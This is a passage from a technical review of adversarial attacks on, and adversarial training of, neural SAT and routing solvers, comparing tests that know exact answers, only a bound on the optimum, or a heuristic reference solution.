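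The attack and the baseline may also differ in the kind of edit they make. A formula with 40 variables and 200 clauses has 16,000 places where a literal could stand, and only about 1,000 of them are filled. If the baseline picks evenly from all the edits that the rule for satisfiable formulas permits, nearly all of its edits add literals, which makes the formula easier to satisfy. The attack can concentrate on deletions. A baseline of random deletions would have shown how much of the effect comes from deleting any literals at all and how much comes from choosing which ones to delete. This problem does not arise for unsatisfiable seeds, because the attack and the baseline both delete or both add.

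### The two route networks

Adding five cities made the decision network answer "no" in most cases where a tour within the target length existed. The attack was less successful when no such tour existed, and attacks on formulas showed the same imbalance.

The flaw in the convex-hull shortcut does not undermine this result. When the reference tour is too long, the target also rises, so the question becomes easier and "yes" labels stay correct.

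ConvTSP held up better. Geisler and colleagues attacked it on maps of 20 cities by adding five more, which raised its average optimality gap to just over 2%. They cite a gap of 2.3% on unaltered maps for farthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly takes the city furthest from the tour so far and inserts it where it adds the least length. They also turned ConvTSP into a decision solver by checking whether the tour it built met the target. The attack lowered its success rate on "yes" questions by about a tenth, but ConvTSP still did better than the network trained for that task. It also cannot wrongly answer "yes", since a tour that meets the target proves that one exists.

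A gap of 2% may understate how badly ConvTSP can do, because the attack was designed to cause wrong links rather than longer tours. A tour with many wrong links can be almost as short as the best one, so an attack designed to lengthen the tour might find maps on which ConvTSP does worse.

Size matters more here than it does for NeuroSAT, because ConvTSP had trained on maps of one fixed size and the attack gave it maps with a quarter more cities. Joshi and colleagues had already found that the network does badly on maps much larger than those it trained on. Adding five cities at random permitted places produces maps the same size as the attack's, so only the drop in performance beyond that baseline counts as an effect of the attack. Geisler and colleagues call their random baselines "surprisingly weak".

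### Hard for the network, easy for a solver

An attack might succeed only because it makes the problem harder for any solver. To check this, Geisler and colleagues timed two exact solvers, Glucose and MiniSat, on 100 formulas with 50 to 100 variables before and after each kind of attack. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Attack | Glucose, before | Glucose, after | MiniSat, before | MiniSat, after |
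|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting literals (unsatisfiable) | 0.190 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Adding clauses (unsatisfiable) | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.151 | 0.059 |
| Editing literals (satisfiable) | 0.132 | 0.139 | 0.098 | 0.138 |

The attacked unsatisfiable formulas were clearly easier for both solvers, but NeuroSAT made more mistakes on them. These mistakes cannot be due to a harder problem, so the difficulty is specific to the network. The speed-up is expected, since neither rule can lengthen the shortest resolution proof and deletion often shortens it.

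The evidence for satisfiable formulas is weaker. Glucose took about as long as before, while MiniSat took 40% longer on average. MiniSat's times after the attack varied so much (the standard deviation was 0.31 milliseconds) that a few slow formulas could explain the increase. There is still reason to expect some extra difficulty, because deleting literals can eliminate every satisfying assignment except the known one, as in the four-variable example, which leaves the solver fewer solutions to find. Either way, the formulas remain trivial for both solvers, which take a fraction of a millisecond on each.

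Exact solvers also have weaknesses, and *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) searches for instances that slow them down. It reports that on its hardest travelling salesperson instance, a basic method that keeps swapping pairs of links while this shortens the tour came within 1% of the optimum in 262 of 300 runs. Finding a good tour was easy, so the exact solver Concorde probably spent its time proving that no better one exists.

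### Why the networks fail

Geisler and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the networks rely on superficial features, they trained on too easy a version of the problem, or they have too little capacity.

NeuroSAT does more than spot superficial features. Its paired training formulas rule out simple clues such as length. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) describes its behaviour as resembling a search rather than a classification from surface statistics. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) gives a similar account of related networks, which gradually satisfy more clauses and can solve problems outside their training distribution with more computation.

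A weak search for solutions would explain why satisfiable formulas are so easy to attack, since it can miss a solution when few remain. It does not explain the errors on unsatisfiable formulas, which have no solution to find. When NeuroSAT classifies one of these as satisfiable, it must be relying on weaker evidence. The attacks therefore suggest that NeuroSAT uses a mixture of search and superficial features.

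It is less clear that the training problems were too easy. The theorem of Yehuda and colleagues concerns fast generators, whereas an exact solver labelled NeuroSAT's training formulas. According to *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024), that is why the formulas were so small, but they also lay near the threshold where random formulas are hard for their size. However, the formulas were all of a narrow kind, as were the route networks' training maps, which were all points scattered evenly over a square. One would expect networks trained this way to fail on unusual instances.

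Networks like NeuroSAT update each node from its neighbours, so they cannot separate two nodes whose surroundings look the same at every distance. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) give a small example in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*. A formula that requires a = c, a ≠ b and b ≠ c is satisfiable, but one that requires a = c, a ≠ b and b = c is not. Each condition takes two clauses of two literals, and in both formulas every literal appears in exactly two clauses. The network therefore has to give both formulas the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of them.

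Such symmetry seems too rare in random formulas to explain the attack results. Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas, forced all literals that a network could not tell apart to have the same value, and used a solver to check whether a solution remained. Random formulas with three literals per clause passed after about three rounds of updating, even with 5,000 variables. Only 234 of 448 formulas from solver competitions passed. If a formula passes, a network of this type could in principle give the right values, but training may not find them.

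A network may also have trouble moving information across a formula. Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, argues that heavily constrained formulas contain bottlenecks, where messages from many nodes must pass through a few links. When Skenderi removed the worst bottlenecks and added other links, NeuroSAT found solutions for 82% of test formulas with three literals per clause, up from 69%. With four literals per clause, the figure rose from 44% to 69%. But each link is a literal in a clause, so removing or adding one changes the formula. Skenderi chose the edits for their effect on the bottlenecks, not on the solutions, and the new formulas may have been easier. Edits that keep a known solution and do not make the formula easier for ordinary solvers would give a cleaner test.

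None of these studies attacked NeuroSAT, so they show which explanations are plausible but not which one accounts for a given failure. Training the networks on attacked instances is a more direct test of the last two explanations.

### Newer solvers

The three networks date from 2018 and 2019, and researchers have hardly used this kind of attack on anything newer. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to attack a newer neural SAT or routing solver with changed problems whose exact answers follow from the seed. Peltonen and Wattenhofer list several successors to NeuroSAT, including QuerySAT, SATformer and SAT-GATv2, but how they would do under the rules described here is unknown. Gal and colleagues produced formulas with built-in labels in 2026, but for training, not for attacks.

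Zhou and colleagues considered adding cities in this way when they attacked POMO, a route-finder that learns by trial and error rather than from solved maps. They objected that the proof is hard to extend to other routing problems and that the published attack needs a network trained on solved tours. The second objection applies to the loss, not to the insertion rule. POMO chooses each next city with some probability, so an attacker could search for new cities that lower the probability POMO gives to the known shortest tour. Zhou and colleagues instead let the attack move any city, so the exact answers behind the 36% gap mentioned earlier come from Concorde rather than the seed.

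*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attacks newer networks that plan routes with several competing goals. It compares their output with solutions from a conventional heuristic, but those solutions may not be optimal.

The rules can also be applied to newer networks, because h doesn't depend on the model. For solvers without usable gradients, Geisler and colleagues suggest a gradient-free search. They also point out that SAT problems can be translated into other problems, such as finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no links between them, so the same edits could test solvers for those. The translated graphs grow quickly, so such a test would be limited to small formulas or need a search that updates only part of the graph at a time.

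## Training on changed instances, and whether accuracy and robustness conflict

The instances that make a network fail can also be used to train it. In adversarial training, an attack searches for the worst permitted change to a training instance, and the next training step adjusts the network to do better on the changed instance. The two steps alternate, so the attack always targets the current network. This makes image classifiers harder to attack but often less accurate on unaltered pictures. Geisler and colleagues argue that solvers for problems such as SAT do not face this conflict in principle, because training with a sound perturbation model never rewards a wrong answer. The argument holds for a solver of unlimited capacity, but experiments with real networks have given mixed results.

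### The trade-off in image classifiers

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on handwritten digits and photographs. With few training pictures, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits, as other ways of varying the data can. With the full training sets, it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, and stronger attacks during training reduced accuracy further. Mixing unaltered pictures into the training did not prevent this drop.

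They explain this with an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are random numbers centred slightly to the label's side of zero. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each centred 0.03 from zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time, so the most accurate classifiers rely on them. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the centres of the weak features to the other side of zero, and their average then has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time.

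No classifier can avoid this conflict. In 100 typical inputs, the strong feature is right in 95 and wrong in 5. A classifier with 99% accuracy gets at least 4 of those 5 right, so when the strong and weak features disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least four times in five. The attacker creates the same disagreement in the other 95 inputs, and the classifier then gets at most 19 of them right. A classifier with 96% accuracy is right at most 76% of the time under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is part of the task.

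### Changes that keep the label

The attack in this task makes an input look like a member of the other class. Suggala and colleagues exclude changes that alter a reference classifier's answer. The most accurate classifier possible changes its answer on nearly all of the attacked inputs, so using it as the reference excludes nearly all of the attacks. They prove that, with this reference, any function that minimises the ordinary error plus some multiple of the attacked error also has the lowest possible ordinary error, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

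Under the usual definition, which expects the original label everywhere within the budget, they prove the same result only if the best classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the budget around each input. They tested this on points from two classes in two squares that lie 2 units apart. The first class makes up 70% of the points in one square and 30% in the other, so no classifier can have an error below 30%. Training against changes of up to 1 unit left the error at 30%. Larger changes can move a point past the midpoint between the squares, and training against those could raise the error.

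For pictures, the reference is usually human vision. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If people are not the most accurate classifier, the proof does not apply, and training a model to agree with them can lower its accuracy. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 survey, also describes the view that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than the task.

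### The argument for exact answers

Nobody has to choose a reference for SAT, because every formula either has a satisfying assignment or does not. Geisler and colleagues adapt Suggala and colleagues' reasoning to such problems.

1. A function that returns the correct answer to every instance makes no errors on clean instances, meaning those that nobody has changed.
2. If the perturbation model is sound, the label of every changed instance is its correct answer. The same function therefore makes no errors under attack either.
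3. No function can do better than zero errors, so any function that minimises the attacked error must also reach zero. If the attacker is allowed to leave a seed unchanged, this function answers every seed correctly too.

Minimising the attacked error therefore never requires sacrificing clean accuracy. The second step fails if h returns even one wrong answer. For example, a perfect route-finder would appear to make an error on the kite-shaped map described earlier. The argument also requires a loss that treats all optimal solutions alike, such as the optimality gap.

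The third step is the hardest to apply to real networks. The published proof assumes that the lowest achievable error is zero, which is true only if the network can compute the correct function. Suppose a small network can learn only two rules. One gets 1% of clean instances and 60% of attacked instances wrong, and the other gets 3% of clean instances and 10% of attacked instances wrong. Training this network requires a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, even though every label is correct.

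Suggala and colleagues prove that this can happen even when no attack changes the label. In their example, a linear classifier is allowed to use only half of the useful features. The most accurate such classifier has an error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible, but attacks succeed on more than 95% of inputs, and it is not necessarily the most robust one. Geisler and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they promise an accurate and robust model only if the network is expressive enough and has enough computing power.

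### What a network can represent

An exact solver such as CaDiCaL is perfectly accurate and robust if it has enough time. It is much less clear that a neural network of practical size could be both. A network like NeuroSAT runs in polynomial time if its number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the formula. If it classified every formula correctly, SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and P would equal NP.

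Using a different network for each formula size would not avoid the difficulty. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if polynomial-size circuits could solve SAT, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes above NP, would collapse. Most researchers believe that its levels are all different. A network that stored the answers would be far too large, because forty variables allow 79,040 clauses of three literals, and so 2 to the power of 79,040 sets of such clauses.

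Peltonen and Wattenhofer cite a tighter limit for graph networks with a fixed number of rounds. Martin Grohe showed in 2023 that these networks can decide only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve. Researchers generally assume that SAT is outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

All of these limits concern growth with size, so they rule out nothing at a fixed size. In the timings by Gal and colleagues, CaDiCaL labeled random formulas with 100 variables in milliseconds, and complexity theory gives no reason to think a network of practical size could not answer those correctly.

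Symmetry is a separate obstacle, and it can affect small formulas too. Peltonen and Wattenhofer study it with the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which labels the nodes of a graph and repeatedly refines each label using the labels of neighbouring nodes. If the test cannot distinguish two graphs, an ordinary graph network gives both the same output. Stronger versions of the test label groups of nodes rather than single nodes. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no group size is enough for all formulas. For any n, there are a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one that the test on groups of n nodes cannot distinguish, and both have a number of variables proportional to n.

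Their formulas encode the problem of giving every link in a graph a direction so that each node has an even number of outgoing links. Each link leaves exactly one node, so the nodes' outgoing counts add up to the number of links, and the problem has no solution when that total is odd. The second formula treats one link as outgoing at both ends, which raises the total by one and reverses the answer, but small parts of the two formulas still look alike.

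Such pairs can create a trade-off even when every label is correct. Suppose a network cannot distinguish the formulas in a group, and most of the clean ones are unsatisfiable while most of the attacked ones are satisfiable. The network has to give them all the same answer, and an answer that is right for most of the clean formulas is wrong for most of the attacked ones.

This limit does not come from SAT being hard. Peltonen and Wattenhofer describe two restricted kinds of formula, both NP-complete to decide. In the first, every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses, so an ordinary graph network must give the same answer to all formulas with the same number of variables. In the second, the formula's graph can be drawn without any lines crossing, and the test on groups of four nodes distinguishes all such formulas. Any formula can be rewritten in the second form,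 but removing each crossing adds 9 variables and 20 clauses.

Networks that set variables one after another instead of answering at once also have this problem, because a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula can still look alike after a fixed share of the variables have been set.

Symmetry is rarer in random formulas than in formulas from solver competitions. In about 40% of the random formulas that Peltonen and Wattenhofer examined, the test gave every literal a different label. In 38 of 69 competition families, at least one satisfiable formula was too symmetrical for an ordinary graph network to predict a satisfying assignment. This was true of 28 of the 35 scheduling problems they evaluated. A network could therefore become robust on random formulas and still be unable to solve many practical ones.

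### Fine-tuning NeuroSAT

Adversarial training on formulas requires a correct label for each changed formula, and sound edits provide one. Geisler and colleagues used such edits to train NeuroSAT further.

After training the network for 60 epochs, or passes through the training set, they added ten more in which they attacked 5% of the training formulas. Severe edits harmed the network, so they reduced the budget for satisfiable formulas from 5% of the literals to 1%. For comparison, they trained a network in the ordinary way on 10% more formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SATLIB and UNI3SAT are outside benchmarks.

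| Test formulas | Original | 10% more data | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 variables | 92.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, random edits | 86.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, random edits | 78.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
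| 100–300 variables | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| SATLIB | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| UNI3SAT | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

Fine-tuning improved both clean and attacked accuracy on formulas from NeuroSAT's own generator, with no sign of a trade-off. The gains on larger clean formulas are especially useful because the network had trained on formulas with at most 40 variables. Accuracy on SATLIB fell by 2.4 points, but it varied by two to five points between training runs, so the fall may be due to chance.

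The improvement under attack is small, though. The fine-tuned network still misclassifies 46% of the attacked formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Part of the gain may also come from edits that reveal the label, such as the clauses that the attack adds only to unsatisfiable formulas. Such edits cannot explain the gains on clean formulas, which contain none.

It is also unclear how much the attack itself contributed, because the fine-tuned network trained for ten extra epochs and the comparison network, though given more data, did not. Training for ten extra epochs on randomly edited formulas would have shown whether the edits had to be adversarial or only varied.

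### Training a route-finder

Zhou and colleagues did find a trade-off when they trained the route-finder POMO against their own attack. That attack moves cities and relies on Concorde for the reference tours, so the results do not test the insertion rule of Geisler and colleagues, but the reference answers are reliable.

The table gives average optimality gaps on 1,000 maps of 100 cities. The attacked maps are the ones that made the original POMO fail. Where there are three models, each produces a tour and the gap is calculated from the shortest one.

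| Training | Models | Clean gap | Attacked gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.144% | 35.803% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0.365% | 0.390% |
| Adversarial, larger network | 1 | 0.335% | 0.406% |
| Adversarial, trained separately | 3 | 0.255% | 0.295% |
| Clean and attacked maps, weighted by difficulty | 3 | 0.135% | 0.344% |
| Adversarial, with penalties for similar weaknesses (TRS) | 3 | 0.098% | 0.528% |
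| Joint training | 3 | 0.118% | 0.236% |

Adversarial training removed almost all of the gap under attack but more than doubled the gap on clean maps. The clean increase is small in absolute terms: on a tour of 100 kilometres, the clean error rises from 144 metres to 365, while the error under attack falls from about 36 kilometres to 390 metres. The increase is larger with 200 cities, where the clean gap rose from 0.736% to 2.151%. At that size, the adversarially trained network did worse on clean maps than on attacked ones, which had a gap of 1.248%.

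Joint training lowered both gaps below those of the original network. For each clean map, it attacks each of the three models separately, producing one changed map per model. It produces another by repeatedly attacking whichever model currently finds the shortest tour. A small network then selects the maps each model trains on. In the published example, one model specialised in clean maps and another in attacked ones. Joint training took 85 hours, compared with 32 for three separate models. Training the separate models for about as long as the joint ones lowered their gaps only to 0.246% on clean maps and 0.278% on attacked ones.

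These results still don't show that the conflict has gone. The main comparison leaves out a set of three ordinarily trained models, which would also benefit from choosing the shortest of three tours. Among the three-model methods, TRS had the smallest clean gap but the largest attacked gap. The main training runs used only one-step attacks, so a longer attack might find failures that this training did not fix. New one-step attacks on the trained models did no better than the old maps, producing gaps of 0.330% for the single adversarially trained model and 0.217% for joint training.

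### Capacity and the training mix

Geisler and colleagues attribute NeuroSAT's remaining failures to a lack of expressiveness, and Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute POMO's trade-off mainly to insufficient capacity. Suggala and colleagues offer some support for the capacity explanation from image classification, where adversarially trained networks became more accurate on clean images as they got larger.

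However, adding parameters is not enough by itself. The larger network in the table has 3.64 million parameters, more than the three separate POMO models combined (about one million each), but it did worse than they did on both kinds of map. Zhou and colleagues suggest that several models can learn different strategies, which a single network may fail to do even when it is large enough.

The two experiments also used different mixtures of instances. About 95% of the formulas in NeuroSAT's fine-tuning were clean, while POMO's standard adversarial training used only attacked maps. That alone could make POMO worse on clean maps, whatever its capacity. Consistent with this, among the methods with three models, training on clean and attacked maps together gave a smaller clean gap than training on attacked maps alone, but a larger attacked gap. Joint training, which also includes clean maps, improved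 on both, so the mixture cannot be the whole explanation.

Later work also trains on clean instances. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) fine-tunes multi-objective solvers on an equal mix of clean and attacked instances, and reports better results on hard and unfamiliar instances.

Zhou and colleagues cite Geisler and colleagues and accept that training on inserted cities avoids the trade-off. This is partly why they chose other attacks for their experiments. But Geisler and colleagues' fine-tuning results are for formulas, and their proof does not cover networks with too little capacity. A direct test would train route-finders of several sizes on maps with inserted cities, keeping the share of clean maps fixed. If too little capacity causes the loss of clean accuracy, that loss should shrink as the networks grow.

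## Tests that know only a bound or a reference solution

A theorem about tours gives testers the exact answer after they insert a city. For job scheduling, vehicle loading and many other practical problems, researchers have no comparable theorem, so a tester may have to test without an exact answer. One option is to allow only changes that cannot make the best possible solution worse. Another is to compare the solver with a program that usually finds good solutions.

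### Changes that cannot make the optimum worse

*A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROCO, a test in which only a bound on the optimal cost is known. The attacker may loosen a problem's constraints or lower some of its costs. Every old solution stays valid and none has a higher cost than before, so the optimal cost cannot rise, but it can fall by an unknown amount. Deleting a clause from a satisfiable formula also loosens a constraint, but the formula stays satisfiable, so its label is still known exactly.

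An attack succeeds if the solver's solution to the changed instance costs more than its solution to the seed. Let C and C′ be the optimal costs before and after the change, and S and S′ the costs of the solver's solutions. The edits guarantee that C′ ≤ C, and success means that S′ > S. Therefore

S′ − C′ ≥ S′ − C > S − C.

The gap between the solver's cost and the optimum has grown by at least S′ − S. If all costs are positive, the same steps with division instead of subtraction show that the percentage gap has grown too. The tester never needs to know C or C′, so even an unsolved instance can serve as a seed.

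The solver's old solution is the certificate. It is still valid and its objective value is at most S, so the new solution, with value S′, cannot be optimal. A solver that always finds the optimum cannot fail this test.

It can miss serious failures, however. Suppose the optimal cost falls from 100 to 90 while the solver's cost falls from 105 to 104. The solver's excess cost nearly triples, from 5 to 14, but the solver passes because 104 is less than 105. A solver that is equally bad before and after the change also passes.

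The attacker can't make a problem more demanding either. Adding a customer usually lengthens the best route, so ROCO excludes this change, which city insertion handles exactly. Zhou and colleagues object that the restriction may limit the search for adversarial instances, and that both ROCO and city insertion are hard to extend to more complicated routing problems.

### How a looser problem can get a worse schedule

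Researchers have long known that conventional methods fail in this way. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied a scheduling rule in which each free processor takes the first job on a fixed list whose prerequisites have finished. Graham proved that removing prerequisites can lengthen the schedule on n processors by a factor of up to 2 − 1/n, or 5/3 for three processors, and that no smaller bound holds in general.

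An example in Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* has nine jobs and three processors. Job 1 takes 3 hours, jobs 2 to 4 take 2 hours each, jobs 5 to 8 take 4 hours each, and job 9 takes 9 hours. Job 9 must wait for job 1, and jobs 5 to 8 must wait for job 4. When job 1 finishes at hour 3, job 9 is the only job ready to start, so it starts then and runs until hour 12. The other two processors finish the last of jobs 5 to 8 at hour 12 too.

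If jobs 5 to 8 no longer have to wait for job 4, they are ready earlier, and they come before job 9 on the list. Job 9 then starts at hour 7, and the schedule takes 16 hours. The optimum is still 12 hours, because jobs 1 and 9 take that long one after the other. The rule's schedule is now a third longer than necessary, although the problem has fewer constraints.

### Fourteen pairs of solver and problem

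Lu and colleagues searched for such failures in four kinds of problem. Their attack only needs to run a solver and check the objective value of its solution, so it works on conventional programs that have no gradients. They trained a network by reinforcement learning to choose the edits, rewarding it whenever an edit made the solver's result worse. They also tried simpler searches, which usually worsened the results slightly less.

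- In job scheduling, the attack removes prerequisites, and a shorter schedule is better.
- In asymmetric routing, travelling from A to B may cost more than travelling from B to A. The attack halves the cost of individual links.
- In maximum coverage, the solver picks a limited number of sets so that the elements they contain have the greatest total weight. The attack adds elements to sets. More weight is better here, so the inequalities turn round and a failure is a fall in weight.
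- In the two-colour version of coverage, the solver maximises the weight of the black elements it covers while covering no more than a fixed number of white ones. The attack adds black elements to sets.

The table gives average results for the smallest instances of each problem, with up to 20 edits for scheduling and routing and up to 10 for coverage. Units differ between problems.

| Problem | Solver | Seed | Random edits | Attack |
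|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 50 jobs | Shortest job first | 1.0461 | 1.0406 | 1.0608 |
| | Critical path | 0.8695 | 0.8828 | 0.9500 |
| | Tetris | 0.8227 | 0.8582 | 0.9397 |
| Routing, 20 cities | Nearest neighbour | 1.9354 | 1.9143 | 2.1858 |
| | Furthest insertion | 1.6092 | 1.5847 | 1.7469 |
| | LKH3 | 1.4595 | 1.4201 | 1.4611 |
| | MatNet (neural) | 1.4616 | 1.4237 | 1.4708 |
| Coverage, 100 sets | Greedy | 0.7349 | 0.7353 | 0.7239 |
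| | CBC, 0.5 seconds | 0.7184 | 0.7020 | 0.5029 |
| | SCIP, 0.5 seconds | 0.7115 | 0.7116 | 0.6788 |
| | Gurobi, 0.5 seconds | 0.7491 | 0.7495 | 0.7409 |
| Two-colour coverage, 30 sets | Local search | 9.5713 | 9.5474 | 9.4861 |
| | Greedy average | 18.0038 | 18.2541 | 17.1414 |
| | Gurobi, 1 second | 18.8934 | 19.2297 | 14.2740 |

LKH3, Keld Helsgaun's program for finding good tours, produced tours that were on average only 0.1% longer after the attack. With only 20 test maps, a single tour that grew by about 2% would be enough to cause that. But LKH3's gap to the optimum grew by at least 0.1% and may have grown by more, because the best tours may have become shorter. Random edits shortened LKH3's tours by 2.7%, so halving links can make better tours possible. Nobody measured how much shorter the best tours on the attacked maps were, though an exact solver could have found them quickly with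 only 20 cities per map.

Nearest neighbour, which always travels to the closest unvisited city, is a real example of the blind spot. Random edits shortened its average tour, so on average the test would record no failure. But LKH3's tours shortened more, and nearest neighbour's excess over LKH3 rose from 32.6% to 34.8%. The random edits differed between the two solvers, so this compares averages, not individual maps.

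The size of a rise is also a poor guide to which solver to use. The attack lengthened the schedules from Tetris, which packs jobs by duration and resource needs, by 14%, and those from shortest job first by only 1.4%. But shortest job first already produced longer schedules on the unedited seeds than Tetris did under attack. Lu and colleagues rank solvers by their results after the attack, which avoids favoring a rule for being consistently poor.

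### What a time limit changes

CBC, SCIP and Gurobi are exact solvers, so they would find the optimum given unlimited time. Lu and colleagues stopped them at a time limit and used the best solution found so far. Any failure therefore shows that a solver was too slow on an instance, not that its method was incorrect. A solver's progress within the limit also depends on the computer, so they adjusted the limit for the machine's current speed, which they measured by repeatedly solving a small standard problem.

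CBC lost 30% of its covered weight on the smallest coverage problems. On some attacked instances it found no valid selection in time, although choosing no sets would have been valid. Gurobi lost about 1% on the same kind of problem.

Gurobi did much worse on two-colour coverage, where it lost 24%. *ROCO*, the version published in 2023, relies on this result when it claims that Gurobi's performance can fall by over 20%. The 24% is an average over ten instances, and the loss was about 12% at the two larger sizes. Gurobi's time limits were tight at those sizes, since it had done worse than the greedy rule even before any attack. When Lu and colleagues removed the limit, Gurobi took much longer on attacked instances than on clean ones, so the edits had made the problems harder for it to solve. Geisler and colleagues' attacks on unsatisfiable formulas, by contrast, made the formulas easier for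 exact solvers.

### Comparison with a heuristic

A heuristic looks for a good solution without proving that no better one exists. If its solution is valid and better than the solver's, the solver's solution is not optimal, and its error is at least the difference between the two. If the solver matches or beats the heuristic, the comparison puts no upper limit on how far either solution is from the optimum.

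Zhou and colleagues, who took their reference tours from Concorde, also tested POMO on planning routes for delivery vehicles with limited capacity. There they used HGS as the reference, a heuristic that combines and improves earlier solutions. Concorde and HGS both have a gap of 0.000% in the results, but HGS has it only because its own solutions are the reference.

The attack raised POMO's gap to HGS from 1.2% to 4.0% with 100 customers, and from 2.1% to 16.2% with 200. The gaps to the optimum may be larger, because HGS stops after 20,000 rounds without an improvement. HGS took 14.6 minutes on the attacked 100-customer problems and 6.6 minutes on the clean ones, which suggests that the attacked problems were harder for it too.

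Not all papers separate exact references from heuristic ones. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) uses language models to write programs that generate hard instances, and scores each one by the ratio of a heuristic's result to that of an optimal algorithm. *ACEvo* (2025) also generates instances with language models, but measures the gap to the "optimal or best-known reference cost". A 5% gap therefore means an error of exactly 5% when the reference is optimal, but at least 5% when it is only the best known.

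### A reference that the solver can beat

*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* shows how weak a reference can be. Besides routing problems, it tests a knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses items for a bag of limited capacity. Each item has two values, so one packing may be better on the first value and another on the second. The correct answer is therefore a set of packings, the Pareto front, which leaves out any packing if another is at least as good on both values and better on at least one.

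Researchers can score a set of packings by plotting each one as a point, drawing the rectangle between that point and a fixed corner, and measuring the total area the rectangles cover. This area is called the hypervolume, and no set of valid packings can have a larger hypervolume than the true Pareto front.

The study's reference program, WS-DP, combines the two values into a weighted total, looks for the packing with the highest total, and repeats this for different weights. This can miss part of the Pareto front even if every search is exact. Suppose the front consists of packings worth (10, 1), (1, 10) and (4, 4). With weights that sum to 1, one of the first two always has a total of at least 5.5, while the third always has 4, so WS-DP never returns it. Measured from (0, 0), the first two packings have a hypervolume of 19 and all three have 28. A less accurate solver that returned (9,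 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) would get 26. It would appear 37% better than the reference, although its own set is not optimal.

The neural solvers in the study often beat WS-DP. On clean instances with 100 items, all three had negative gaps, of −3.5%, −3.2% and −3.9%. Of the 36 average knapsack gaps the study gives for unattacked instances from four distributions, 27 are negative. The most negative is −6.5%, for the solver PMOCO. WS-DP's solutions therefore cannot be the correct answers in those cases.

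All nine gaps under the study's own attack are positive, between 2.2% and 7.1%, so the neural solvers returned non-optimal sets on at least some attacked instances. This does not prove that the attack made them worse. With 100 items, PMOCO's hypervolume was 0.8549 on clean instances and 0.6023 on attacked ones, while WS-DP's was 0.8283 and 0.6483. Suppose the true fronts had an average hypervolume of 0.92 on the clean instances, and WS-DP found the true fronts on the attacked ones. PMOCO would then be 7.1% below the optimum on both clean and attacked instances. WS-DP would have to be about 10% below the optimum on clean instances. That is a large gap, but the published figures do not rule it out.

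The fall in hypervolume is not proof either, because the reference's hypervolume also fell. The best achievable hypervolume may have been lower on the attacked instances.

Comparing a solver with even an imperfect reference can show a weakness that a one-sided bound misses. The same study applied ROCO's edits to routing problems with two goals and 100 cities. The hypervolume of the neural solver EMNH rose from 0.6653 to 0.6914, so on average there would be no failure under ROCO's own criterion. But the reference improved by more, and EMNH's gap to it widened from 2.15% to 2.53%.

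The table ranks the three kinds of test from strongest to weakest.

| What the tester knows | What a recorded failure proves | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The exact answer | The solution is not optimal, and the size of its gap | Nothing, for that instance |
| That the optimum is no worse than before | The solution is not optimal, and the solver's distance from the optimum has grown by at least the change in its result | The distance may have grown anyway |
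| A heuristic's solution | The solution is not optimal, by at least its distance from the reference, but the change may not have made the solver worse | The solver and the reference may both be far from the optimum |

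## Image classification, small pixel changes and what people see in them

A program can check whether an assignment satisfies a formula or add up the length of a tour, but the only programs that can check whether a picture shows a cat are other classifiers, which also make mistakes. Researchers who attack image classifiers therefore start from a picture that people have labelled and assume that every picture close enough to it has the same label.

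### Distance and budget

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Each number usually runs from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contains small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

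Researchers mainly use two measures for the size of a change to this list. The maximum-change norm is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to thousands of dimensions. For a change δ, they are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

In the notation used for formulas and tours, G(x, Y) contains every picture x′ whose distance from x is within the budget, and h(x′, x, Y) is always Y.

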